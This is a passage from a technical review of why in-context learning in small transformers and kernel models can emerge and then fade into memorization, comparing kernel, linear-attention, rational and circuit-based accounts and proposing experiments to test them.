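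This suggests a way to reconcile the findings. In the small tasks, even small networks can learn to copy a label almost perfectly, so extra size mainly improves recall. Inferring a rule from examples of ordinary language is harder, and size improves that ability too, so a larger language model can memorize more of its training text and still follow its context more often.

Kapl and colleagues trained three language models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens: a standard one with 36 layers, a looped one with 28 distinct layers, and one that started with fewer layers and grew to 36 by copying them. The looped model's loss fell more between early and late tokens than the standard model's, but it was higher throughout, so part of the larger fall may reflect poorer early predictions. The model that grew during training also gained more from context than the standard model, and it predicted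 late tokens better. Since these two models ended at the same size, the difference between them must come from how they were trained.

The proposed reconciliation still lacks a direct test. Researchers could train language models of several sizes on the same text, with invented facts repeated a known number of times, then contradict those facts in the context. If the explanation is right, larger models should give the stored answer more often than smaller ones when following the context only requires copying a word, but follow the context more often when they have to infer a rule from several examples.

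## Generalization as incomplete memorization in kernel models

Some accounts explain transience by competition between circuits that a transformer builds during training. Turnbull and Simon found that kernel models also generalize first and memorize later, although they build no circuits because their features are fixed and training only changes how the features are combined. They argue that ridge regression is roughly the memorizing predictor, dMMSE, without its finer details, so a model that learns simple functions first passes close to ridge regression on its way to dMMSE.

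### Kernel regression and spectral bias

In kernel regression, a fixed function $K(z,z')$, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ training inputs, and training finds the weights that fit the training targets. Here, an input $z$ is a whole sequence, with the $L$ example pairs and the query $x_{L+1}$ joined into one list of $L(d+1)+d$ numbers.

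This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, usually infinite, set of features of $z$. Training determines how much each feature contributes but doesn't change the features. Training a transformer also changes the features, which is known as feature learning.

The kernel also determines which parts of a function it learns first. We can split any target function into components, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that measures how strongly the kernel responds to it. After n examples, kernel regression has on average recovered a fraction

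$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}$$

of component $i$. The threshold ζ falls as n grows. Without regularization, its value is the one at which the fractions for all components add up to n, so the examples act as a budget that goes mostly to components with large eigenvalues. At ζ = 0.01, for example, a component with eigenvalue 1 is 99% learned and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 is 1% learned.

For many common kernels, simple components such as low-degree polynomials have the largest eigenvalues. The tendency to learn simple components first is called spectral bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes it in deep networks, which learn the slowly varying parts of a function much faster than the rapidly varying ones. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) linked the two cases by proving that training in very wide networks can be decomposed into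 the eigenfunctions of a kernel, each learned at its own rate. More data has a similar effect to more training. According to *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), the error falls faster for components with larger eigenvalues as the number of training examples grows.

### An example with two tasks

The one-dimensional example from the first section, with stored tasks $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, shows why a simplified memorizing predictor can generalize. With only these two tasks, the dMMSE formula reduces to

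$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \tanh\left(\frac{s}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{L} x_i y_i$$

This is an S-shaped curve that quickly levels off at 1 or −1 as $s$ moves away from zero. Its simplest useful approximation is a straight line through the origin. For standard normal inputs, the line with the lowest squared error on the two training tasks is $s/(L+2+\sigma^2)$.

The ten examples from before, each with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, come from the new task $w = 0.5$. They give $s = 5$, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ the line's estimate is 5/12.25 = 0.41. Ridge regression gives 0.49 and dMMSE gives 1.00. The line was fitted to data from only two tasks, but its estimate for a third is close because a straight line cannot bend towards the stored tasks.

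### From the mean task to memorization

The same argument works in d dimensions with M tasks. Given unlimited data, kernel regression learns the average target for each context, which is dMMSE. With less data, it learns the low-degree part of dMMSE. To find that part, Turnbull and Simon expand dMMSE in polynomials of the numbers in $z$. (They write T and β for M and $w$, and scale the inputs to have variance 1/d in each direction.)

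The size of each term depends on how well it predicts the target on the training data. A product $y_i x_i$ of one example's label and input equals $w/d$ on average, so it carries one noisy copy of the task. The query's own label adds another copy. A term with $k$ such products therefore has a coefficient that depends on products of $k+1$ copies of $w$, averaged over the M training tasks. All even-degree terms vanish by symmetry. The main terms are:

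| Degree in $z$ | Products $y_i x_i$ used | Statistic of the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Mean |
| 3 | One | Covariance |
| 5 | Two | Skewness (third order) |
| 7 | Three | Kurtosis (fourth order) |

The last column lists cumulants, which leave out whatever the lower orders already imply. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the mean and covariance are zero, so skewness and kurtosis here measure departures from normality.

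At degree 1, the model ignores the context and applies the mean training task $\bar w$ to the query. At degree 3, it corrects this guess using the examples. If the training tasks vary equally in all directions, the estimate of the task becomes approximately

$$\hat w_3 = \bar w + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\bar w\right)$$

Ridge regression also starts from $\sum_i y_i x_i$, but multiplies it by the inverse of a matrix built from the context inputs. In a long context, the inputs cover all directions about equally, so the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, and multiplying by its inverse roughly rescales the sum. Ridge regression is then close to the degree-3 estimate.

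To see where the factor comes from, suppose that the mean task is zero and the labels have no noise, and again write $s$ for $\sum_i y_i x_i$. On average $s$ equals $(L/d)w$, so multiplying it by d/L would give the right task on average. But $s$ also varies with the random inputs, and the multiple with the lowest squared error is smaller:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s^\top w]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2} = \frac{L}{L(L+d+1)/d} = \frac{d}{L+d+1}$$

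The average estimate is then $\frac{L}{L+d+1}\,w$. Turnbull and Simon describe this factor as the fraction of the generalizing solution that degree 3 captures. For L = 16 and d = 8 it is 0.64, and label noise of variance 0.25 lowers it to 0.59. At these sizes the approximation to ridge regression is rough. Without noise, least squares recovers an eight-dimensional task exactly from 16 examples, while the degree-3 estimate has 36% of the squared error of always predicting zero.

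A degree-5 term that corrects for inputs that cover the directions unevenly supplies some of the missing part. It adds a fraction $\frac{(d+1)L}{(L+d+1)(L+d+3)}$, or 0.21 here, for a total of 0.85. Whether learning degree 5 helps on new tasks depends on the training set, because the terms that encode the skewness of the M tasks are also of degree 5. If the tasks are skewed, those terms pull estimates towards the stored tasks, and the error on new tasks usually starts to rise.

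A second result, which is exact and does not involve polynomial degree, is that the dMMSE formula becomes ridge regression if we replace the M stored tasks with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. Ridge regression with that mean and covariance is therefore dMMSE with every cumulant above the second removed. With d tasks or fewer, the tasks do not vary in at least one direction and the estimate there stays at the mean, so generalizing in every direction requires at least d + 1 tasks.

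This explains why training on M tasks leads to a solution that suits other tasks, which was the first part of the puzzle. The training objective favours dMMSE throughout, and spectral bias determines which part of dMMSE the model has learned so far. Unlike the rational model, the theory predicts the learning curve without fitting any parameters to training runs.

### How much data each stage needs

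The kernel needs about $L^2d^2/2$ training sequences (8,192 for $L = 16$ and $d = 8$) to learn the degree-3 terms. This is roughly the number of products of two numbers in $z$, which have larger eigenvalues than the degree-3 terms. None of these products helps to predict the target, but the fraction of each term learned depends only on the eigenvalues, so the kernel uses data to learn the products anyway.

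Memorization takes far more sequences than generalization. In the paper's main example, with d = 5, L = 7 and 16 tasks, the experiments stop at 50,000 sequences, while the predicted curves continue to $10^{12}$ to show the rise in error on new tasks. The measured errors closely match the prediction up to 50,000 sequences, but this range includes only the mean-task and generalizing stages.

Two choices in that experiment also make agreement with the theory easier. The kernel omits the useless even-degree terms, so the experiment does not test the count of $L^2d^2/2$. Turnbull and Simon rescaled the inputs in each context to cover all directions equally, which makes ridge regression exactly a degree-3 polynomial. A separate experiment with an ordinary Gaussian kernel, at M = 1, 4, 16 and 256, is a fairer check, and its learning curves also matched the theory. The method for finding the eigenfunctions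 has no general proof, but its predictions agreed with numerical calculations for four different kernels.

Random-feature networks made it possible to reach the memorizing stage. The first layer of these two-layer networks keeps its random starting weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. Such a network approximates a kernel but can learn from a continuous stream of new data. With d = 4, L = 5 and eight tasks, error on new tasks fell below that of dMMSE after $10^5$ to $10^6$ sequences, as the network learned the degree-3 term. After about $10^7$ sequences, the network began to learn degree-5 terms and the error rose again. Transience therefore does not require feature learning or competing circuits.

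The timing differs greatly from the formula, which gives only 200 sequences for these values of d and L. The formula applies to a kernel fitted exactly to its data, whereas these networks took gradient steps on 1,024 new sequences at a time. Reaching the degree-3 stage took roughly 100 to 1,000 steps, so the constraint was probably the number of steps rather than the amount of data. The theory predicts the order of the stages under gradient descent much better than their timing.

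### Four tasks are enough

If generalization depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this with d = 3 and four tasks, the minimum of d + 1. They adjusted the tasks to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With L = 96, the degree-3 term should capture 96% of the generalizing solution.

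A random-feature network trained on these four tasks began to generalize after about a million sequences and reached nearly perfect accuracy on new tasks. It had still not memorized the four tasks after nearly $10^9$ sequences, although in theory it eventually would. The experiment was run only once, and random-feature networks memorize very slowly. It shows that a model can generalize from very few tasks, but not that a transformer would keep doing so. Training a transformer on nine tasks chosen this way in eight dimensions would be the corresponding experiment.

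More tasks were needed when they were drawn at random. At d = 8 and L = 15, random-feature networks behaved like dMMSE on new tasks up to M = 4 and kept improving until about M = 64. Turnbull and Simon present this as the task diversity effect without feature learning. However, they stopped each run once its error was close to the lowest the degree-3 term could achieve, long before memorization would begin. The improvement therefore reflects how well a random sample of M tasks reproduces the mean and covariance of the full distribution, not where the task diversity threshold lies.

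### Gaussian tasks or many tasks

A random sample of $M$ tasks looks more like the Gaussian distribution it came from as $M$ grows. The entries of its skewness, kurtosis and higher cumulants shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$. Turnbull and Simon argue that this is the main reason task diversity helps, and that how Gaussian the tasks are matters more than their number.

They tested this in 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, by changing the shape of the task distribution while keeping M at 256. The setting was close to that of Raventós and colleagues, with d = 8, L = 16 and noise of variance 0.25. All three training sets had a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in every direction:

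| Training tasks | Size of fourth-order cumulant | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random normal draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalizes, then memorizes first |
| Symmetric, kurtosis reduced | 2.39 | Generalizes for longer, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, almost no kurtosis | At most 0.002 | Still generalizes after 300,000 steps |

In the symmetric sets, every task $w$ was paired with its opposite, $-w$, which removes skewness and all other odd-order cumulants. Comparing the two symmetric sets therefore isolates the effect of kurtosis better, though not completely, because the procedure that produced them also reduced their sixth-order cumulants. The comparison still shows that the number of tasks alone does not determine when a transformer memorizes. The symmetric sets also strengthen the objection to the rational model's penalty on table length, because each should need a table only about half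 as long as 256 unrelated tasks would, yet the transformers memorized them later than the unrelated tasks.

The kernel theory explains the order in this experiment better than it explains the delay. In kernel regression, the fraction of a component that is learned depends on its eigenvalue, not on its size in the target. Reducing the kurtosis should therefore make the degree-7 step smaller without starting it much later. In a network that learns features, larger components of the target can also be learned faster, which may explain the delay. The kernel theory omits this effect because its features are fixed.

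The number of tasks also limits how closely the training set can match a normal distribution. A polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $d$ variables has $\binom{d+k}{k}$ coefficients. If there are fewer tasks than coefficients, some nonzero polynomial of this kind equals zero at every task. Its square then averages to zero over the training tasks but not over a normal distribution, so the two must differ in some moment of order $2k$ or below. In eight dimensions, matching a normal distribution's moments up to order four takes at least 45 tasks, up to order six at least 165, and up to order eight at least 495. No choice of 256 tasks can therefore remove all the statistics that allow memorization, however long the transformer takes to use them.

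### What linear attention can and cannot learn

Another group of exact theories simplifies the transformer itself. Like the regression model of Shi and colleagues, these theories use linear attention, which omits the softmax, the exponential weighting that lets ordinary attention concentrate on a few items. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, reduce one such layer to the prediction

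$$\hat y = x_{L+1}^\top\left(U\,\frac{d}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i + u\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i^2\right)$$

where the d × d matrix $U$ and the vector $u$ contain everything the layer learns. (The paper combines them in one matrix, Γ, and writes k and ℓ for M and L.) The prediction is linear in these weights, so training amounts to a ridge regression whose solution has a formula.

Lu and colleagues use this formula to calculate the average error on training tasks and on new tasks as d goes to infinity, with L and M proportional to d and n proportional to $d^2$. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results. The theory predicts the effect of task diversity and, when there is little regularization, a peak in the error when n is about $d^2$, the number of learned weights. Transformers with softmax and MLP layers showed a similar peak, and the number of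 sequences at which it occurred also grew roughly as $d^2$.

Lu and colleagues define memorization as a lower error on training tasks than on new ones. In the limit of long contexts and plentiful data, this gap disappears abruptly at M = d. Below that point, it is

$$\left(1-\frac{M}{d}\right)\left(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\frac{n}{dL}\right)$$

where ρ is the noise variance. With half as many tasks as dimensions and almost no noise, the gap is about 0.5, where always predicting zero has an error of about 1. The reason is geometric. M tasks span at most M directions, and the layer has no reason to learn about the rest.

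Like the task diversity threshold, the transition occurs at a number of tasks roughly proportional to d. But at d = 8 it would occur at eight tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found their threshold above $2^{14}$. In the linear theory, the transition occurs when the training tasks cover all directions. A transformer's training set covers them long before the network stops memorizing individual tasks.

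Linear attention cannot memorize tasks as dMMSE does. In the two-task example, dMMSE is the curve $\tanh(s/\sigma^2)$, while linear attention can produce only a straight line in $s$, plus a multiple of $\sum_i y_i^2$. With more tasks, dMMSE weights each one by an exponential of its squared error, and no choice of $U$ and $u$ reproduces those weights. In Turnbull and Simon's terms, the layer can represent the degree-3 stage but not the terms that lead to dMMSE. It therefore cannot model a network's shift from ridge regression to predicting from the stored tasks.

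Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve a similar layer at finite size and follow it through training. If the weights start at zero, the weight in direction $i$ after training time t is

$$\theta_i(t) = \left(1-e^{-\Lambda_i t}\right)\theta_i^*$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is its final value and $\Lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue determined by the training data and the weight decay. Directions with large eigenvalues are learned first, as in kernel regression.

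Each training sequence in their model has its own task, so M equals n, and memorization means fitting those particular sequences. With d = 10 and L = 100, the layer has 110 relevant weights. When it was trained on ten sequences, it fitted them almost perfectly, but its error on new sequences rose. With 100 training sequences, that error fell steadily. The rise with ten sequences is ordinary overfitting caused by too little data. In the experiments on transience, the tasks or item-label pairs recur, but the sequences do not.

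Extensions of the linear theory have not yet removed its main restriction. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses several layers of linear attention, but leaves the effects of repeated tasks to future work. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the labels a nonlinear function $f(w^\top x)$ plus noise. A linear attention layer learns only the linear part of $f$, and the rest acts as additional noise. If $f$ squares its input, there is no linear part, and neither more tasks nor longer contexts help. If $f$ cubes its input, 60% of the label variance comes from the linear part, and the layer cannot learn the remaining 40%.

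### Why the argument does not extend to classification

Turnbull and Simon's theory covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to later work. In regression, dMMSE and ridge regression give different answers on the training data, and ridge regression is approximately a simplified form of dMMSE. In item-label classification, by contrast, copying and recall both give the right answer when every context contains the query's match, so copying is not an incomplete version of recall.

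Polynomial degree does not separate the two strategies either, so a preference for low degree does not determine which comes first. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, with d = 63, a crude form of copying adds up the context labels, each multiplied by the similarity between its item and the query. This sum has degree 3, since each term multiplies a label, a number from an item and a number from the query. But a general cubic polynomial in the query alone has more than 43,000 coefficients, enough to fit the labels of 10,000 random items.

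*In-context classification* (2026) extends the linear-attention approach to classification, but says its exact results probably do not carry over to other architectures. A kernel theory of transience in classification would have to compare the eigenvalues of copying and recall directly, including how they change with L and M.

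## How well the accounts predict measured transience

Most of the accounts explain why a switch happens, and several predict what will delay it, but far fewer predict when it will happen. The table separates what researchers fitted or set by hand from what they predicted without further adjustment.

| Account | Main assumption | Prediction about the switch | Fitted or set by hand | Predicted | Task |
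|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Weight decay favours the circuit that needs less norm | To in-weights learning if M is below a critical value | Speeds and efficiencies in the simulation | Return to memorizing when the dataset shrinks | Modular addition |
| Gated predictors | The network uses whichever predictor has the lower expected error | Comes after enough sightings of an item | Constants in the worked example | Common classes switch first | Synthetic classes, Omniglot |
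| Race model | Copying and memorizing learn separately from the same remaining loss | Needs heavier weight decay on attention | Memorization exponent, from separate networks | Threshold in M grows as $L^{1.43}$ (measured: $L^{1.41}$) | Classification with exact copies |
| Singular learning theory | Training trades loss against the LLC | Comes later as M grows | Nothing fitted to switching times | Order of the solutions | Linear regression |
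| Shared parts | Both strategies use the same layer-2 heads | Happens only if copying ends with a higher loss | Size of that loss, conflict between strategies, learning speeds | ICL lasts when query and match are identical | Omniglot |
| Rational model | Training weighs loss against program length | Time grows faster than linearly with M | Three parameters per map | Held-out points; switching times, the last two too early | Urns, regression, classification |
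| Two thresholds | Speed decides what comes first, capacity what can come later | Delay becomes infinite near M = 7,000 | Exponent and upper threshold | Slowing the generalizing circuit raises the lower threshold | Markov chains |
| Kernel theory | The model learns simple parts of dMMSE first | Comes with the higher-order statistics of the tasks | Nothing fitted to training runs | Kernel learning curves; lower kurtosis delays memorizing | Linear regression |

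Only the rational model predicts the training step at which a network switches, and only after researchers have fitted its three parameters to networks trained on the same task. Most other successful predictions are about the direction of an effect or the order of events, and the accounts often make the same ones. For example, nearly every account is compatible with a later switch at higher M, so observing one provides little evidence for any account over the others.

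### Whether memorizing must have the lower loss

The accounts have the most trouble explaining the 2023 experiments of Singh and colleagues, where ICL faded even though copying could answer every training sequence. If copying and recall end with exactly the same prediction loss and copying is the simpler solution, most of the accounts predict that ICL should last. In the rational model, the evidence for memorizing is proportional to the loss gap, so it stays at zero and only the penalty on the longer program remains. In singular learning theory, the preference for the simpler solution grows in proportion to log n. The gated model keeps the strategy with the lower total loss so far, which is usually the one learned faster, and the shared-parts model keeps the one learned first.

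If copying and recall have equal losses, only weight decay can produce a switch from copying to recall. In the circuit-efficiency account, this happens if recall needs less norm, and in the race model, if decay weakens attention more than the memorizing MLP. The kernel theory does not cover copying and recall. None of the accounts therefore explains how ICL could fade without weight decay when the losses are exactly equal. The networks of Singh and colleagues had no weight decay.

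The tie was probably not exact. Three research groups have made copying as easy as possible, and ICL lasted each time. In *Strategy Coopetition*, the context and the query showed the same drawing. Chan, Chen and colleagues used a noiseless synthetic task with a single context pair. Nguyen and Reddy used exact copies, and ICL lasted when weight decay was very weak. These results favour the accounts in which a difference in final loss drives the switch.

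The cause of the difference is less clear. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention never focuses completely on the match, but this alone need not leave a permanent gap. Suppose the right label gets 90% of the attention, a single wrong label gets 10%, and later layers multiply the difference by a factor $s$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-0.8s})$, which is 0.018 at $s = 5$ and 0.0003 at $s = 10$. It goes to zero as $s$ grows with the weights, although at $s = 5$ it is still nearly three times the loss with perfect focus. Amplifying a wrong match, however, makes the answer more confidently wrong. Such a match could occur when a drawing resembles the other character in the context.

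Using identical drawings removes both problems at once, so the experiment in *Strategy Coopetition* cannot show which one mattered. Comparing the cross-entropy loss of networks trained only to copy with that of networks trained only to recall would measure the gap directly.

### Whether weight decay is needed

Transience does not generally require weight decay. Besides the Omniglot networks, Carroll and colleagues' regression networks lost generalization without it. To observe the switch in urn networks at M = 256 and M = 512, Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training instead of adding weight decay, as some earlier studies had. These cases rule out circuit efficiency as a general explanation, at least in the form that relies on an explicit penalty.

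These results are weaker evidence against the race model, which needs weight decay only because copying has no lasting disadvantage in its task. In the regression and urn tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lower loss, so nothing else is needed to favor it.

The accounts disagree more sharply about what weight decay does once it is present. Moderate decay on the whole network preserved ICL in Omniglot, heavier decay on attention removed it in Nguyen and Reddy's networks, and strong decay removed generalization in He and colleagues' networks for modular arithmetic. These results can't be compared directly because the tasks, architectures and ways of applying the penalty differ. In *Strategy Coopetition*, ICL lasted in a two-layer, attention-only network when the drawings were identical. Adding MLP layers to this network and applying weight decay only to the attention layers could settle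 part of the dispute. If the race model applies to this task, the network should then lose ICL. The gated model gives no reason to expect this loss unless the decay also makes copying less accurate.

### How the switching time grows with task diversity

The accounts predict different growth rates. If all M items are equally common and each needs a fixed number of sightings, as in the gated model, the switching time should grow in proportion to M. The rational model predicts faster growth with no fixed limit, while Gibson and colleagues fit a delay that becomes infinite at a finite M. Published measurements seem to support all of these and slower growth as well, partly because researchers date the switch by different events:

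| Event that dates the switch | Task | Growth with M |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are closest to ridge regression | Regression, small network | About $M^{0.47}$ |
| Error on new tasks is lowest | Regression | About $M^{1.1}$ from 32 to 128 tasks, then $M^{0.6}$ up to 362 |
| Network is halfway between the two predictors | Urns | Faster than M |
| Training loss falls below that of the best generalizing predictor | Markov chains | Fitted curve diverges near 7,000 |

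The first row comes from Raventós and colleagues. The exponents in the second row are calculated from the steps that Carroll and colleagues report. The times in both rows mark the beginning of the decline, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues give the time of its midpoint. If the decline becomes more gradual as M increases, the midpoint time can grow faster with M than the start time. Carroll and colleagues' learning rate was also still rising when these minimums occurred, which could have made the later ones occur sooner.

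Even within one network, when transience appears depends on the test. In a short side experiment with 12,800 characters, Singh and colleagues saw no decline on the ordinary ICL test, but accuracy was already falling on a harsher test that swaps the labels of familiar characters. The harsher test detects the switch sooner because recall produces an answer that competes with copying, while on the ordinary test it produces none.

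ICL declined more gradually when each character was the query less often. Singh and colleagues used eight times as many characters with an eighth as many drawings of each, so each character was the query an eighth as often while each drawing was the query as often as before. The result favours counting sightings per class, as the gated model does, over counting them per image. Results from skewed data are consistent with this. With a Zipf exponent of 1, a character in the middle of the ranking appears about a quarter as often as it would if all characters were equally common, and ICL peaked later and declined slowly.

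The number of times a model must see a character before it switches from ICL to in-weights learning differs between experiments. In the standard run of Singh and colleagues, ICL was still improving after 500,000 steps of 32 sequences, when each of the 1,600 characters had been the query about 10,000 times. In the Omniglot runs of Chan, Chen and colleagues, where ICL on rare characters also rose and fell, a typical rare character was the query only about 200 times in 100,000 updates. In the gated model, this number can vary with the error of copying, but nobody has measured that error in both settings and calculated the two switching times from it.

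The conflict between the rational model and the diverging delay can be tested without new training runs, by fitting both formulas to the same delays to see whether the data already favour one. From 128 to 1,024 Markov chains, faster-than-linear growth would lengthen the delay more than eightfold, while the power law of Gibson and colleagues, taken alone, lengthens it by only about a third. But their fit also includes an offset, so the measured delay may have grown by a different factor. Neither result refutes the other so far, because the faster-than-linear growth comes from urns and the divergence from Markov chains.

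### Whether generalization can last for good

Singular learning theory, the rational model and the kernel theory all imply that a network should eventually memorize any finite set of tasks, as long as memorizing has the lower loss and the network can represent the memorizing solution. With the capacity threshold of Gibson and colleagues, the second condition would not hold.

The long runs do not show whether networks keep generalizing because they lack the capacity to memorize. Turnbull and Simon's transformers memorized 256 regression tasks drawn at random, but were still generalizing at the end of training on 256 tasks with almost no kurtosis. Since they had room for 256 tasks in the first case, limited capacity probably does not explain the second. Generalization can therefore outlast a long experiment without a capacity limit, and the same might be true of the networks that Raventós and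 colleagues placed above their threshold.

Wurgaft and colleagues expect networks at high M to memorize eventually, but that is also an extrapolation. Some of their urn networks levelled off between the two predictors, which neither side predicts.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer a parallel. According to Gibson and colleagues, recent studies find that these models generalize early in training and that memorization starts later when the dataset is larger. Beyond a dataset size that depends on the model, late overfitting disappears. This makes a finite limit more plausible for transformers, but it doesn't help determine whether 7,000 is the right number for Markov chains.

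A better test would distinguish slow memorization from an inability to memorize. Researchers could train the Markov-chain transformer on 10,000 chains and give its last MLP a fixed random code for the true chain, so that the network no longer has to infer which chain generated the sequence. If it still never beat the best generalizing predictor, even with more training, the limit would probably be in storing and retrieving the chains. If it did beat that predictor, 7,000 would be too low an estimate of how many chains the MLP can store.

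### Whether transience needs separate circuits

The loss of an induction head cannot explain every case of transience. Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks generalized and then began to memorize, even though training could not build circuits in them. Transience also appears in transformers without induction heads. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that their urn networks have one layer, and that predicting from colour counts does not require matching an item to an earlier one.

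*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) reports a small experiment on a simple network in an appendix. Each sequence contains 30 labelled points on a sphere in three dimensions, and the network has to label a new point. Each point takes the label of the nearest of five hidden class vectors. In the paper's main experiments, every sequence has new class vectors, so the network cannot memorize them. The appendix experiment instead used only M fixed sets of class vectors and added an MLP after the single attention layer. The researchers tested ICL with class vectors that the network had never seen.

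| Sets of class vectors, M | ICL on new sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | Never takes hold; the network memorizes almost at once |
| 4, 8 and 16 | Appears, then slowly fades |
| 512 and 2,048 | Persists for longer |

At M = 16, accuracy on new sets peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the 16 training sets continued to improve. Thirty points show only roughly where the border between two classes lies, but a network that recognizes a familiar set can use the exact border. Memorizing therefore has the lower loss, as in regression, and nearly all the accounts predict the observed pattern. Transience is harder to explain when both strategies can be perfect, and this experiment does not test that case. It confirms that transience extends to a new task but does not help distinguish between the explanations.

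In the paper's main experiments, the attention layer mostly learned the same weighted vote as the attention head in Nguyen and Reddy's race model, extended to more than two labels. The paper derives this vote as one step of gradient descent on the labelled examples, with a step size that depends on the context.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that at M = 16, the attention weights resembled this solution, with some noise, when ICL peaked, but no longer did by the end of training. The network seems to have repurposed its only attention layer for memorizing, which also requires attention because the network must identify which of the 16 sets it was given. This agrees with *Strategy Coopetition*, where both strategies used the same layer-2 heads, and does not fit a model of two independent circuits that add their outputs. However, the later weights are hard to interpret because the MLP also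 transforms the attention layer's output.

Accounts with separate circuits still explain some results better than the alternatives. Gibson and colleagues raised the lower threshold in M by slowing only the attention that the generalizing circuit uses, and the kernel theory has no equivalent of that intervention. The race model's prediction of how the threshold grows with context length also relies on measuring the memorizer alone. Both tasks involve matching or copying, which a dedicated circuit does well. For regression, no comparable intervention has shown that transformers need separate circuits to switch between memorizing and generalizing.

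### Replications and natural data

Transience itself is well replicated in small networks. Panwar and colleagues found it in regression, He and colleagues in modular arithmetic, and Park and colleagues in Markov chains. None of these researchers co-wrote the 2023 Omniglot paper. *Softmax > Linear* is a less independent replication because Saxe and Singh co-wrote both it and the 2023 paper.

Transience can be limited to a narrow range of M. In the classification task of Wurgaft and colleagues, it often appeared at only one or two of the 11 values of M, even though each value was double the one before. A study that samples M sparsely could miss it.

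There is much less evidence from natural data. The closest test, by Singh and colleagues in 2023, used the vectors that LLaMA language models use to represent tokens. The researchers removed tokens such as single bytes and most non-English characters, then grouped the remaining 29,612 by similarity. The main datasets had 3,200 classes of five tokens each. One class contained variants of "supply", "specified" and "provided", while others had no obvious theme. The researchers then trained a network to learn an arbitrary label for each class, using sequences built like those in the Omniglot task.

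ICL faded in all eight datasets, but it reached a lower peak than with images, and with some random starting weights it never appeared. Only a mild form emerged with 1,600 classes of ten tokens. The datasets use the geometry of real word vectors but not the order of words in real text, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a model learns to predict language.

Singh and colleagues wrote at the time that transience had not yet been documented in large language models. They suggested that language delays it, because text has many different tokens with a skewed distribution. Weight decay might delay it further. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that weight decay improved language-model performance only late in training, and Singh and colleagues speculated that this is when ICL would otherwise have decayed. But weight decay could have improved those models for many other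 reasons, and loss on text does not measure ICL separately from other abilities.

The question matters in practice because developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, to get models that are cheaper to run. If ICL faded during such training, the loss might not show it. Developers could detect the decline by testing the model throughout training on tasks that require ICL, and stop early if necessary.

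Unlike the Omniglot task, ordinary text keeps introducing names, numbers and definitions that no model has memorized, so copying from the context always lowers the loss on some tokens. Under most of the accounts, this difference would be decisive. The gated model would then predict that a language model comes to answer from its weights about facts it has seen thousands of times but continues to use the context for rare ones. Scores on a general test of ICL could stay flat or improve while this happened. The fine-tuned Gemini Nano model showed something similar for a handful of names, but its training prompts never contained the answers.

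Public language models with saved checkpoints, such as the Pythia series, allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often particular facts occur in the training text, contradict those facts in a prompt, and record at each checkpoint whether the model follows the prompt. The gated model predicts that prompt-following will peak and then decline, earlier for common facts than for rare ones. Testing invented facts as well, for which the weights store no answer, would help separate this pattern from a general change in how models handle false statements.
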